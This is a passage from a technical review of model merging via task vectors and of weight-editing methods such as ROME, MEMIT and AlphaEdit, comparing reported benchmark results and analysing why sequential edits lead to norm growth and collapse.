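| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0% | 73.5% | 45.3% | 84.5% | 75.7% |
| Linear copy | 76.7% | 78.8% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 76.9% |
| Linear copy with K-FAC penalty | 85.8% | 86.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 78.7% |
| Linear copy with penalty computed from other tasks' data | 85.0% | 85.6% | 90.9% | 91.1% | 81.3% |
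| A separate model for each task | – | 90.9% | – | 93.8% | 85.9% |

The K-FAC penalty added about 7 points to the linear copy of ViT-B/32, while a version that kept only the diagonal of the curvature matrix added less than 2. Both penalties were applied to the same kind of linear model, so the difference shows how much a better curvature estimate can matter even without linearization error.

The penalty also improved subtraction. For ViT-B/32, accuracy on the subtracted task fell to 3.4%, compared with 9.3% for the linear copy without the penalty and 20.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher than with either of the other methods.

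Computing the matrices for all eight image tasks took about four minutes, using 128 examples per task. For ViT-B/16, an intermediate CLIP model, the matrices took up about 550 megabytes. Compression reduced this to 70 megabytes but lowered accuracy by about one point.

Ordinary networks can use the penalty too, although the formula is then only approximate. Porrello and colleagues combined it with fine-tuning only the attention layers, which keeps a transformer closer to linear. For ViT-B/32, merged accuracy rose from 78.2% to 83.1% with the best coefficient, and from 22.5% to 60.3% with a coefficient of 1.

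### Making weight updates orthogonal

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose a penalty that needs no information about the other tasks. They start from the idea that a pretrained model may use separate internal features for separate tasks. They prove that this separation would prevent interference in a linearized network, and connect it to weight matrices with perpendicular columns.

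Their evidence that CLIP assigns different features to different tasks is that the angles between columns cluster around 90 degrees. This is weak evidence, because the angles between random columns would do the same. Two random vectors with 768 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.04, which puts them within a few degrees of perpendicular.

The method, OrthoReg, adds the following penalty for each weight matrix's update ΔW:

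‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

OrthoReg pushes the columns of an update to be perpendicular to one another and to have length 1. This doesn't by itself separate the updates for different tasks. For example, two tasks could both have the identity matrix as their update, which meets the condition even though the updates are identical. The proof that OrthoReg reduces interference therefore also relies on a statistical argument that different tasks' updates become nearly perpendicular. It also assumes that the gradient on a typical input from a task points in roughly the same direction as that task's vector.

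In practice, the vectors for different tasks did become more nearly perpendicular, and the merged models improved. The last column below divides the merged accuracy by the relative accuracy to estimate how well the separate models performed:

| Model | Version | Merged accuracy | Relative accuracy | Estimated single-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | 70.3% | 77.6% | 91% |
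| ViT-B/32 | With OrthoReg | 73.4% | 93.9% | 78% |
| ViT-L/14 | Ordinary | 84.1% | 89.2% | 94% |
| ViT-L/14 | With OrthoReg | 88.2% | 100.1% | 88% |

Liu and colleagues interpret a relative accuracy of 100% as almost no interference. But the estimates suggest that much of the rise in relative accuracy came from weaker single-task models. For ViT-B/32, single-task accuracy fell by about 12 points while merged accuracy rose by 3. The method is still useful for someone who needs one merged model, but anyone who could run the separate models would do better with ordinary fine-tuning.

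OrthoReg lowered accuracy on subtracted tasks as well, from 25.1% to 18.6% in ViT-B/32. For linear copies, which already interfered less, the additional drop was at most about 2 points.

### Where large coefficients fail

Adding every vector from ordinary fine-tuning with a coefficient of 1 gave merged accuracies of 32.0% in ViT-B/32 and 45.3% in ViT-L/14, below the pretrained models' 48.4% and 65.0%. The best coefficient raised those figures to 73.5% and 84.5%. Tuning the coefficient improved accuracy by 41.5 points in ViT-B/32, but by only 2.1 in its linear copy. This suggests that curvature causes most of the loss of accuracy at a coefficient of 1, although the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because ordinary and linear fine-tuning produce different vectors.

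A smaller coefficient avoids the collapse but scales down every task's contribution equally. Choosing the coefficient normally requires validation data from all the tasks, which may be unavailable when different people trained the models. The K-FAC penalty reduces the need for this tuning, since accuracy barely changes between a coefficient of 1 and the best value.

Subtraction has a similar limit. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that a large coefficient can damage general abilities as well as the behavior being removed, and that the damage may vary across demographic groups. A single control task such as ImageNet can miss this damage, so a model that keeps 95% of its ImageNet accuracy may have lost much more on untested tasks.

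### Using curvature to merge tasks in sequence

When tasks arrive over time, a developer can merge each new model into the previous result. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (Phan, Cha and colleagues, 2025) approximates each task's loss as a quadratic around that task's fine-tuned weights. If all the losses have the same curvature in every direction, the plain average of the weights minimizes the total loss. Otherwise, models with steeper losses should count more in the average.

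For example, suppose two tasks share one weight. The first task's loss has its minimum at 1 and a curvature of 9, and the second task's loss has its minimum at 2 and a curvature of 1. The plain average of the two minima is 1.5, but the total loss is lowest at (9 × 1 + 1 × 2)/10 = 1.1.

Phan and colleagues estimate the curvature of each weight from the squared gradients that Adam already records. They also fine-tune linear copies to reduce interference. After merging, they adjust the merged model so that its features on the latest data match those from before that merge. The formula depends on each quadratic approximation being accurate at the merged weights, which is less certain the farther apart the individual models are.

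### Evidence from language models

The six language tasks in Porrello and colleagues' experiment are quite similar. In five, the model judges how the meaning of one sentence relates to that of another, and in the sixth it judges whether a passage answers a question. Ordinary addition reached 75.7% and the K-FAC penalty raised this to 78.7%, but joint training on all six tasks reached 83.6%.

Interference no longer explains most of that shortfall. The version with the K-FAC penalty had a relative accuracy of 98.9%, which implies that its separate models averaged only about 80% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The separate models of the linear copy without the penalty averaged about 83%. Linearization and the penalty each seem to have lowered single-task accuracy by about 3 points, so reducing interference further would gain little.

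*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) presents TaLoS, which aims to reduce interference without linearizing the model. TaLoS updates only the weights to which the outputs have low sensitivity across tasks. To first order, changing these weights should have little effect on the outputs for other tasks' inputs. In Porrello and colleagues' comparison, TaLoS reached 79.7% on the image tasks with ViT-B/32, about 6 points more than ordinary fine-tuning. On the language tasks it reached 76.3%, an improvement of less than 1 point.

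The TaLoS paper also tested ordinary task vectors on three T5 models. Merged models kept 85% to 91% of single-task accuracy, similar to the results for the largest CLIP model. Subtraction was less selective than in CLIP, leaving accuracy at 40% to 43% on the chosen task and 45% on the control task. In CLIP, accuracy on the chosen task fell to between 20% and 24%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed above 60%. The pretrained models' starting accuracies differ, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy each model lost, but they show that strong results for subtraction in CLIP may not carry over to language models.

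T5-base has about 220 million weights, far fewer than current chatbots have, and the experiments on it don't test dozens of unrelated skills. The comparison of short and long fine-tuning used only image models. Weight changes may interfere less in larger models, as the CLIP results suggest, but more tasks and longer fine-tuning could offset that advantage.

Weight disentanglement assumes that each task has its own inputs, such as the photographs of cars and the handwritten digits in the image benchmark. But a chatbot may have to answer the same question accurately, politely and in French. If a separate task vector teaches each of these behaviors, all three vectors have to affect the outputs on the same prompts, so their effects can't be confined to separate inputs. Adding the vectors then works only if the combined change happens to produce all three behaviors.

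## What a single weight edit changes

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, whereas model editing usually changes only one or a few matrices. The most common editors are locate-then-edit methods. Many of these build on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

To choose which layer to edit, Meng et al. ran GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one internal state at a time to its value without the noise. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the name recovered up to 8.7 points on average, and most of this effect came from the feed-forward blocks. ROME therefore edits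 a matrix in one of those blocks.

### A layer as a linear memory

The matrix W multiplies an input vector k to produce an output vector Wk. ROME treats k as a key that identifies the subject and Wk as a value that holds facts about it. To store a new fact, the method needs a matrix Ŵ that returns a new value v* for the subject's key k*. Among all such matrices, it picks the one that changes the outputs for typical keys least, measured by the average of ‖Ŵk − Wk‖². The solution is

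Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C, the covariance matrix, is the average of kkᵀ over typical keys. The difference v* − Wk* is the change that the edited key needs. Any other key k receives this change multiplied by

k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The original derivation assumes that pretraining left W as the best least-squares fit to the facts it stores. The version above doesn't need that assumption. It follows *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the weight growth that repeated edits cause.

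Suppose keys have two entries, C is the identity matrix and the edited key is (1, 0). The multiplier for any other key is then that key's first entry. The key (0.6, 0.8) receives 0.6 of the change, and (0, 1) receives none.

Changing the covariance matrix C changes which keys the edit disturbs. If the two entries of typical keys tend to rise together, so that C has 1s on its diagonal and 0.75 off it, the multiplier becomes zero for (0.6, 0.8) and −0.75 for (0, 1). With this matrix, the edit disturbs keys like (0.6, 0.8) less because they are common, and disturbs rarer ones more.

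### What is exact and what is approximate

ROME computes k* by placing the subject's name after several short random texts and averaging the resulting keys. It finds v* by gradient descent on the value itself, raising the probability of the new answer while the rest of the model stays fully nonlinear. A penalty keeps the predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the originals.

The edit is therefore exact inside the layer, and finding v* doesn't rely on a linear approximation of the later layers. The method still makes two approximations. First, it uses a covariance matrix that Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 keys at ordinary tokens in Wikipedia. This matrix represents average text, so it may do little to protect a few closely related names from the edit. Second, the method assumes that later layers will respond suitably to the new value in sentences that weren't used to choose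 it.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, which stores many facts at once. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference is that ROME requires the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT uses least squares to balance errors on new and old keys. For a single edit, MEMIT's formula makes a fraction s/(1 + s) of the requested change, where s = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k* and C₀ is C multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect old keys. If s is 4, the edit makes 80% of the requested change.

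MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, six in the case of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The edit to the first layer is meant to produce a sixth of the change, the edit to the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last, which is meant to produce all of the remainder. Changing one layer alters the inputs to the next, so MEMIT recomputes the keys and the remaining change after each layer. This limits the error from outdated values, as recomputing the gradient did in the two-weight network.

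### How far a linear prediction holds

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, tested how well a first-order formula predicts the effect of changing one layer. They took 100 facts and the language model Qwen3-4B. For each fact, they computed the gradient g of the correct answer's score with respect to the weights of layer 10, then moved those weights a distance η along the gradient. The linear formula predicts that the score will rise by η‖g‖. They fitted a straight line to the actual and predicted changes across the 100 facts:

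| Step size η | Slope (1 is ideal) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The predictions were nearly exact up to a step of 0.001 and still good at 0.01. At 0.1, they bore little relation to the actual changes. Taylor's theorem leads one to expect this loss of accuracy when an update is too large.

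The test covers single gradient steps in one layer of one model, so it doesn't show how errors grow over a whole fine-tuning run. ROME's updates point in a different direction from these steps, and their length depends on the requested change. With identity covariance, that length is ‖v* − Wk*‖/‖k*‖. The table therefore doesn't show whether real edits stay within the accurate range, or whether a step of 0.01 is long enough to change an answer.

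### Accurate predictions of contradictory changes

A linear formula can correctly predict that an update will make a model less consistent. To first order, an update Δ changes a statement's score by the inner product of Δ and the statement's gradient. Every update that raises a fact's score would lower its negation's score by the same amount only if the two gradients were exactly opposite, with a cosine of −1.

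Chang and colleagues measured this cosine for 410 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", scoring the same answer after each prompt. The cosine averaged 0.85 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in Qwen3-30B and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B. If the two gradients have equal length and a cosine of 0.85, a step along the original prompt's gradient that raises the answer's log-probability by 1 after that prompt also raises it by 0.85 after the negated prompt.

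These gradients came from the last block and the output layer, not from layer 10, where the step-size test took place. Both prompts in a pair lead to the same answer word, and the output layer has weights specific to that word, so some of the similarity probably comes from the shared word rather than from negation. Comparing unrelated prompts with the same answer would show how much of the similarity comes from the word.

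Even under a linear approximation, an update can raise a fact's score while lowering its negation's. Suppose the fact's gradient is (1, 0) and its negation's is (0.85, 0.53). The update (1, 0) raises both scores, but the update (1, −3.5) raises the fact's by 1 and lowers the negation's by about 1. Finding the second update requires including the negated sentence in the calculation. That update is also more than three and a half times as long as the first, so its Taylor errors and side effects can be larger.

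Chang and colleagues prove that for every update to yield logical consistency under negation, gradients must separate the pair of entities from the relation between them, and negation must reverse the sign of the relation part. For consistency under reversal, statements such as "A is B's parent" and "B is A's child" must have identical gradients.

Chains of facts cause a deeper conflict. A question about the profession of someone's sibling depends on two facts being true together, so the paper studies how the gradient of "p and q" could follow from those of p and q:

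1. "p and p" means the same as p, so combining p's gradient u with itself must give u.
2. Negation reverses the gradient, so combining −u with itself must give −u.
3. The paper also requires that statements whose gradients cancel in a weighted sum still cancel after each is joined to the same further statement. This makes the combination linear in each of its two inputs.
4. The two minus signs in step 2 then cancel and give u. So u equals −u, which is possible only if u is zero and no small update can affect the fact.

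The theorem depends on strict assumptions. Suppose a model computes the probability that two independent facts are both true by multiplying their probabilities. If an update raises the first from 0.2 to 0.3 while the second stays at 0.9, the product rises by 0.09, exactly as the linear formula predicts. The theorem excludes this case because the product's gradient depends on the current probabilities as well as on their gradients. Chang and colleagues show that linearity alone can't guarantee that an edit spreads correctly, but they acknowledge that chosen update directions or higher-order effects could still make it do so.

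### Other statements about the same subject

ROME's design makes it hard to confine an edit to one statement. A language model processes text from left to right, so its state at the end of "Danielle Darrieux" can't depend on whether the next words are "is" or "is not". Sentences that continue either way have the same key at that point and receive the same change. Averaging k* over different preceding texts also helps the edit apply to other questions about her.

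Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested negation with nine editors. These are the percentages of cases in which Llama-3-8B gave the target answer after MEMIT edits:

| Dataset | Edited with "is", tested with "is" | Edited with "is", tested with "is not" | Edited with "is not", tested with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
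| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

Lower numbers are better in the last two columns. The paper describes a complete collapse on all four datasets, but the 6.2% on Wiki-CounterFact doesn't fit that description. Each model had received 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so some of the failures may come from accumulated damage. Unedited language models often mishandle negation too.

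Qwen2.5-7B was better at repeating a new fact than at recognizing it. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, it gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but correctly judged the corresponding statement true or false only 37.3% of the time.

An edited model can also favor the new answer on questions about something else. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked MEMIT-edited models about other properties of the edited subject. The new answer was more likely than the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. When they asked about the edited property of a different subject, the figure was 18% to 21%.

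This difference helps explain why ROME did well in early tests and worse in later ones. In the original tests on GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.9% of edited facts. For other subjects that shared the old answer, the old answer was still more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. But those tests didn't cover other facts about the edited subject.

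### Implied facts

The RippleEdits benchmark includes facts related to the edited one. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the benchmark with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The answer to "profession of the sibling of Prince" should change to the new sibling's profession, while the name of Prince's mother should stay the same.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editors on this benchmark with GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the implied facts changed correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. ROME's figures were 60.5% and 65.9%.

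Facts that should have stayed the same were disturbed more often when their keys were similar to the edited key, as the formula for overlapping keys predicts. This is only a correlation, since the researchers compared existing facts and didn't vary the keys. For implied facts, results were best when the keys were moderately similar, while very similar keys could make it harder to store different answers.

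However, a model may not need to store every implied fact. Ye and colleagues found that recent chat models often used an edited fact correctly in complex questions, even after edits by older methods that do poorly when a model must complete a sentence directly. If an edit changes who someone's sibling is, a chat model can recall the new sibling and then work out that person's profession, so the edit has to change only the sibling. The success rate depended strongly on the model's general abilities.

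### Edited facts in free text

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested single edits on questions that models had answered wrongly. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama-2-7B, far below the roughly 96% in earlier reports. Two of these methods, which store edits outside the original weights, lowered the average, while ROME and MEMIT scored above it, at 58.5% and 55.2%.

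Much of the gap came from the way earlier studies tested edits. They supplied the correct preceding words at every step of an answer and cut the text off at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues removed these aids one after another on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B:

| Test (each row keeps the changes above it) | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, correct preceding words supplied, score for matching words | 98.5% | 96.5% |
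| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Text continues until it stops naturally | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last drop was the largest. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. On the full set of questions, ROME and MEMIT scored higher, at 69.1% and 64.9%, so the exact size of the last drop is uncertain.

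### Which failures come from linearity

ROME chooses v* to make the words of the answer likely, but that goal doesn't specify what should come after them, so the failure to stop has little to do with a Taylor approximation. Ye and colleagues argue more generally that many different models satisfy an edit request equally well but give different answers about negated or implied statements. A more accurate approximation of the same goal wouldn't determine which of these models the edit produces.

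Huang and colleagues improved results by changing the goal of the edit while keeping a linear least-squares update. They planned new values for the edited fact and its implied facts together, and put stronger limits on changes that threatened facts meant to stay the same. Measures of both spread to implied facts and preservation of other facts improved by at least 7%. The method also rejects edits predicted to fail, which may account for some of the gain.

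Interference between keys, by contrast, comes from linearity, even though the layer's formula is exact. In the two-dimensional example, no edit to the matrix can change the output for (1, 0) while leaving the outputs for both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) unchanged, because (1, 0) is a weighted sum of the other two. In a nonlinear memory, an edit could change the output for (1, 0) alone.

But the same overlap helps an edit work on rephrased questions. In Yang and colleagues' standard test on Llama-2-7B, GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, answered only 38% of rephrased questions correctly, compared with 74% for ROME.

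Nonlinearity in the later layers is harder to isolate. Researchers could apply real ROME updates and check how well first-order predictions in the same layer match the changes in the scores of negated and implied statements. If the predictions were accurate but the answers were still wrong, the problem would be the edit's goal or direction. If the predictions were inaccurate but became accurate for smaller updates, the cause would be curvature.

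## Thousands of weight edits in sequence

A developer who corrects a deployed model by editing its weights must do so repeatedly, because facts keep changing. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the matrix produced by the previous one. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and co-workers reported that over many such edits, models first lose earlier edits and other abilities gradually, then lose almost everything within a short stretch of edits.

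In later studies, researchers apply 10,000 or 20,000 edits to one model, one at a time or in rounds of 100. At intervals, they test whether the model gives the new answers, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether its answers about other subjects have changed. They also run general language tests and record the norm, or overall size, of each edited matrix. Most edits come from CounterFact, a set of invented changes such as making Manila the twin city of Lyon, or from ZsRE, a set of questions with short answers.

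A CounterFact score near 50% can mean that the model no longer works. Many studies count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, and count another subject as undisturbed if the old answer is still more probable. If a model's output doesn't depend on the question, the same answer is more probable in both cases, so the two scores add up to 100%. After 20,877 MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8B scored 50.95% and 49.05% on these two measures in tests by Mingda Liu and colleagues. On ZsRE, where the new answer has to be the most probable one, it scored 0.95%.

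### How one edit affects the next

For each edit, the method computes the current value for the subject's key k from a matrix W that already contains all the earlier edits, and it finds the new value by running the edited model, so errors from earlier edits affect the next update. But the covariance matrix in the editing formula still describes typical keys in the original model, so the formula does not specifically preserve the values for the keys of earlier edits.

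Suppose the output is a single number, W starts at (0, 0), and the covariance matrix is the identity. The first edit requires an output of 1 for the key (1, 0), which makes W equal to (1, 0). The second requires an output of 1 for the key (0.6, 0.8). The current output there is 0.6, so the edit adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and W becomes (1.24, 0.32). The second key's output is now correct, but the first key's has risen to 1.24. Solving for both facts together gives W = (1, 0.5), which fits both exactly. Neither edit had any Taylor error inside the layer, so the damage comes from leaving the first key out of the second calculation.

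Most methods edit several layers, which adds another source of error. Changing one layer alters the keys that reach later layers, so a covariance matrix from the original model describes those keys less accurately as edits accumulate. Methods that edit only one layer avoid this problem because that layer's keys are computed before the edited weights are applied.

### Why the norm can grow exponentially

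Mingda Liu and colleagues trace collapse to a feedback loop between the matrix and the values that each edit writes. With an identity covariance matrix, an edit replaces only the part of W that acts on the key k, so

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

where v_old is the value before edit n and v_new the value after it. The norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. The rest of the argument relies on measurements:

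1. Keys have nearly the same length throughout, so 1/‖k‖² is roughly a constant c.
2. The average squared lengths of the old and new values both rise in a straight line with ‖W‖². The slope is steeper for new values (s_new) than for old ones (s_old).
3. Each edit therefore multiplies the average squared norm by about 1 + c(s_new − s_old), apart from a constant term. This factor is above 1, so the growth is exponential.

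If the squared norm grows by 0.1% per edit, the norm is about 150 times larger after 10,000 edits. Straight lines fitted the logarithm of the norm well for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and GPT-J. But the argument relies on a measured difference between the slopes that it doesn't explain, so the growth might not continue at the same rate.

One long run departed from this pattern. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, applied 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J in rounds of 100. The norm of one layer's weights rose from 105.5 to 20,946.7. It grew 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits but less than fourfold over the next 8,000. Had it kept growing 53-fold every 2,000 edits, it would have ended about 400 million times larger than it began. The sum of the weights' absolute values rose less than sixfold, so a small share of the weights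 must account for most of the final norm.

Norm anchoring breaks the feedback loop by rescaling every new value to a fixed length before writing it. The length comes from 1,000 trial edits on the original model, which took about eight minutes for Llama-3-8B. Since new values no longer grow with the matrix, s_new becomes zero and the factor in step 3 falls to 1 − c·s_old. In the experiments the factor was between 0 and 1, so the predicted norm approaches a limit.

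The table gives the number of edits before a combined CounterFact score fell to 60 or below. AlphaEdit restricts updates to directions that barely affect typical keys and accounts for earlier edits. RECT discards the smaller changes in each update.

| Model | Method | Without anchoring | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| Llama-3-8B | RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 4,000 | No collapse in 20,877 |
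| GPT-J | MEMIT | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| GPT-J | RECT | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 17,000 | No collapse in 20,877 |

Anchoring delayed every collapse but prevented it only when combined with AlphaEdit. MEMIT still failed without the rapid norm growth, so norm growth can't be the only cause.

Changing the order of the edits gave further evidence for the feedback loop. When the edits with the largest updates came first, MEMIT's score after 300 edits was 51.5, compared with 85.9 in the usual order. With anchoring, the score was about 91 in either order. Anchoring also didn't weaken single edits, and the score after 4,000 edits varied by less than one point across anchor lengths from 4.6 to 6.0.

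### Linear, logarithmic and constant limits

Bingqing Liu, Wei Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, prove worst-case limits on the norm that look incompatible with exponential growth. Their limits depend on how a method treats earlier edits. The last column applies each kind of update to a model with one weight, where every key is 1, the old keys count as much as one edit, and each of 10,000 edits requests a rise of 1:

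| Treatment of earlier edits | Largest possible growth after t edits | One-weight example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | C_r t / (2√λ_min) | 5,000 |
| Adds their keys to the covariance matrix | (C_r C_k / α)(1 + log t) | 8.8 |
| Gives the same result as editing all t facts together | C_r C_k / α | 1.0 |

C_r is the largest requested change to a value in a single edit, and C_k is the largest norm of a key. λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of original keys, and α is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the average of kkᵀ over keys.

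In the one-weight example, a method that doesn't account for earlier edits adds 0.5 every time. A method that stores the keys from earlier edits adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, because each new edit is balanced against more old ones. Both keep adding because each request sets a target above the current weight. The joint method measures targets from the original weight, so 10,000 requests for a weight 1 above the original all have the same target, and the weight ends just below that target.

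The limits assume that C_r stays fixed, but Mingda Liu and colleagues measured new values that grow with the matrix. The matrix can grow at most linearly if requests are bounded, but it can grow exponentially if they increase in proportion to it. Bingqing Liu and colleagues acknowledge that C_r and C_k may rise with the weights, so their theorem doesn't rule out an explosion near collapse. They observed one when they added earlier keys to MEMIT, whose norm shot up after about 6,000 edits as accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply.

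The logarithmic and constant limits also rely on the assumption that the edits' keys span every input dimension. The experiments on Llama-3-8B don't satisfy it, because the edited matrices take inputs with 14,336 entries and 10,000 keys can't span that many dimensions. Only longer sequences of edits could satisfy it. Without this assumption, a similar argument for the joint method gives a limit that grows with the square root of the number of edits.

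Measured norms also kept rising slowly under the joint method. In Qwen3-8B, the norm of one layer rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000. It rose by 7 over the second thousand edits and by 3 over the last thousand. The norms of the four other edited layers rose by 4% to 12%.

### Sequential updates that match a joint edit

The joint solution doesn't require storing every past edit. Let W₀ be the original matrix and rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ the change that edit i requests from it. Bingqing Liu and colleagues keep two running sums:

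- A, which starts as the weighted matrix of the original keys and gains kᵢkᵢᵀ with each edit
- B, which starts at zero and gains rᵢkᵢᵀ with each edit.

The edited matrix is then W₀ + BA⁻¹. The same result follows from updating the previous total change Δ:

Δ_new = Δ + (r − Δk)kᵀA⁻¹

The term Δk subtracts what earlier edits contributed, and A includes the new key and all the old ones. The squared-error objective is quadratic in the matrix, so the update is an exact Newton step with up-to-date curvature, as in deleting data from a least-squares model.

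The two formulas give the same result on paper but not on a computer. After 10,000 CounterFact edits on Qwen3-8B, these were the shares of edits for which the new answer was the most probable:

| Calculation in 32-bit precision | Success |
|---|---|
| All facts edited together | 91.3% |
| Running sums, applied to the original matrix each time | 91.3% |
| Repeated updates to the matrix, with a fresh inverse of A | 88.2% |
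| Repeated updates to both the matrix and the inverse | 81.2% |

Rounding errors alone therefore caused losses of up to ten percentage points. The last version was also the fastest, taking about 9 hours for 10,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit. The 9-hour figure doesn't apply to the version that matches joint editing exactly. Storing the original matrices for five layers takes about 1 gigabyte, regardless of the number of edits.

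Success on Qwen3-8B still fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000. Editing all the facts together also gave 91.3%, so editing them in sequence can't explain the loss. With more edits, a linear layer has to trade off accuracy among more overlapping keys, and the later layers may also respond less predictably.

The guarantee holds only when each layer has its own fixed targets, which isn't the case in the usual multilayer version of MEMIT. On Qwen3-8B, using targets from the original model gave 89.7% success on CounterFact, slightly below the 92.1% for joint editing. Recomputing the targets with the edited model raised success to 93.8%. On ZsRE, the same change raised it from 88.8% to 98.3%, well above the 91.3% for joint editing. So matching the joint edit is not always the best goal when several layers interact.

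### Which directions repeated edits disturb

Two edited matrices can have the same norm and behave very differently, so researchers have also studied the directions of the changes. Any matrix is a sum of singular components. Each component takes the part of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a singular value and produces an output along one direction.

Zhang and colleagues found that a small part of this structure supports much of Llama-3-8B's general ability. When they kept only the largest components, whose singular values add up to at most 5% of the total, the model retained about 63% of its score on general language tests. They also added random changes of equal overall size to different groups of components. Changes to the largest components did the most harm, while changes to the smallest had little effect. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a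 group of large components contains fewer directions, so each direction changes more.

They then applied 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. By the end, the largest components were nearly perpendicular to their original directions, and the model had collapsed. But general ability began to fall rapidly after round 10, while the components' overall similarity to the originals didn't drop sharply until after about round 15. It is therefore unclear whether the rotation caused the collapse or only accompanied it.

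Their method, REVIVE, provides stronger evidence because it intervenes. It decomposes the original matrix, marks the largest components as protected, and removes any part of an update that acts on a protected input direction or changes a protected output direction. With REVIVE, the norm of the GPT-J layer that had reached 20,946.7 ended at 163.5. Versions of Llama-3-8B edited with REVIVE kept 86% of their general test performance on average after 10,000 edits, while performance was close to zero by 3,000 edits with MEMIT alone and by 8,000 with AlphaEdit alone. But REVIVE also makes updates smaller, which could explain part of the benefit. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions would show how much depends on which directions are protected.

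*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces the fragility to shifts in hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers. It compares each shift with how much the hidden states usually vary in that direction. Suppose they usually vary by 0.01 in some direction and every edit shifts them by 0.001. After 10 edits the total shift equals the usual variation, and after 1,000 it is 100 times as large.

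This linear law assumes that all the shifts point the same way. If their signs were random, the total would grow only with the square root of the number of edits. The law also assumes that the principal directions, which describe how the hidden states vary, stay fixed. But Ren and colleagues found that the directions with the least variation, where the law predicts the greatest relative damage, drift rapidly under sequential editing. They suggest that real damage may be worse than the linear prediction. The drift makes the prediction unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is too low or too high.

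A large relative shift may also be harmless if later layers barely use that direction. Ren and colleagues say they measure fragility, not importance. Larger shifts went with lower editing success, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT, −0.86 for ROME and only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. In a model that is breaking down, anything that grows with the number of edits would correlate with falling success, so these correlations don't show what causes the decline.

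The two accounts are compatible because Zhang and colleagues study large components of the weights and measure harm to performance, while Ren and colleagues study weak directions in the hidden states and measure relative change.

### Methods that last for 10,000 edits or more

Norm anchoring and REVIVE gave similar results on Llama-3-8B, and the two sets of tests used the same CounterFact measures:

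| Method | Edits | New answer more probable | Same, with reworded question | Old answer more probable for other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% |
| MEMIT | 20,877, one at a time | 51.0% | 51.0% | 49.1% |
| UltraEdit | 20,877, one at a time | 60.1% | 52.9% | 43.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 20,877, one at a time | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| AlphaEdit with norm anchoring | 20,877, one at a time | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% |
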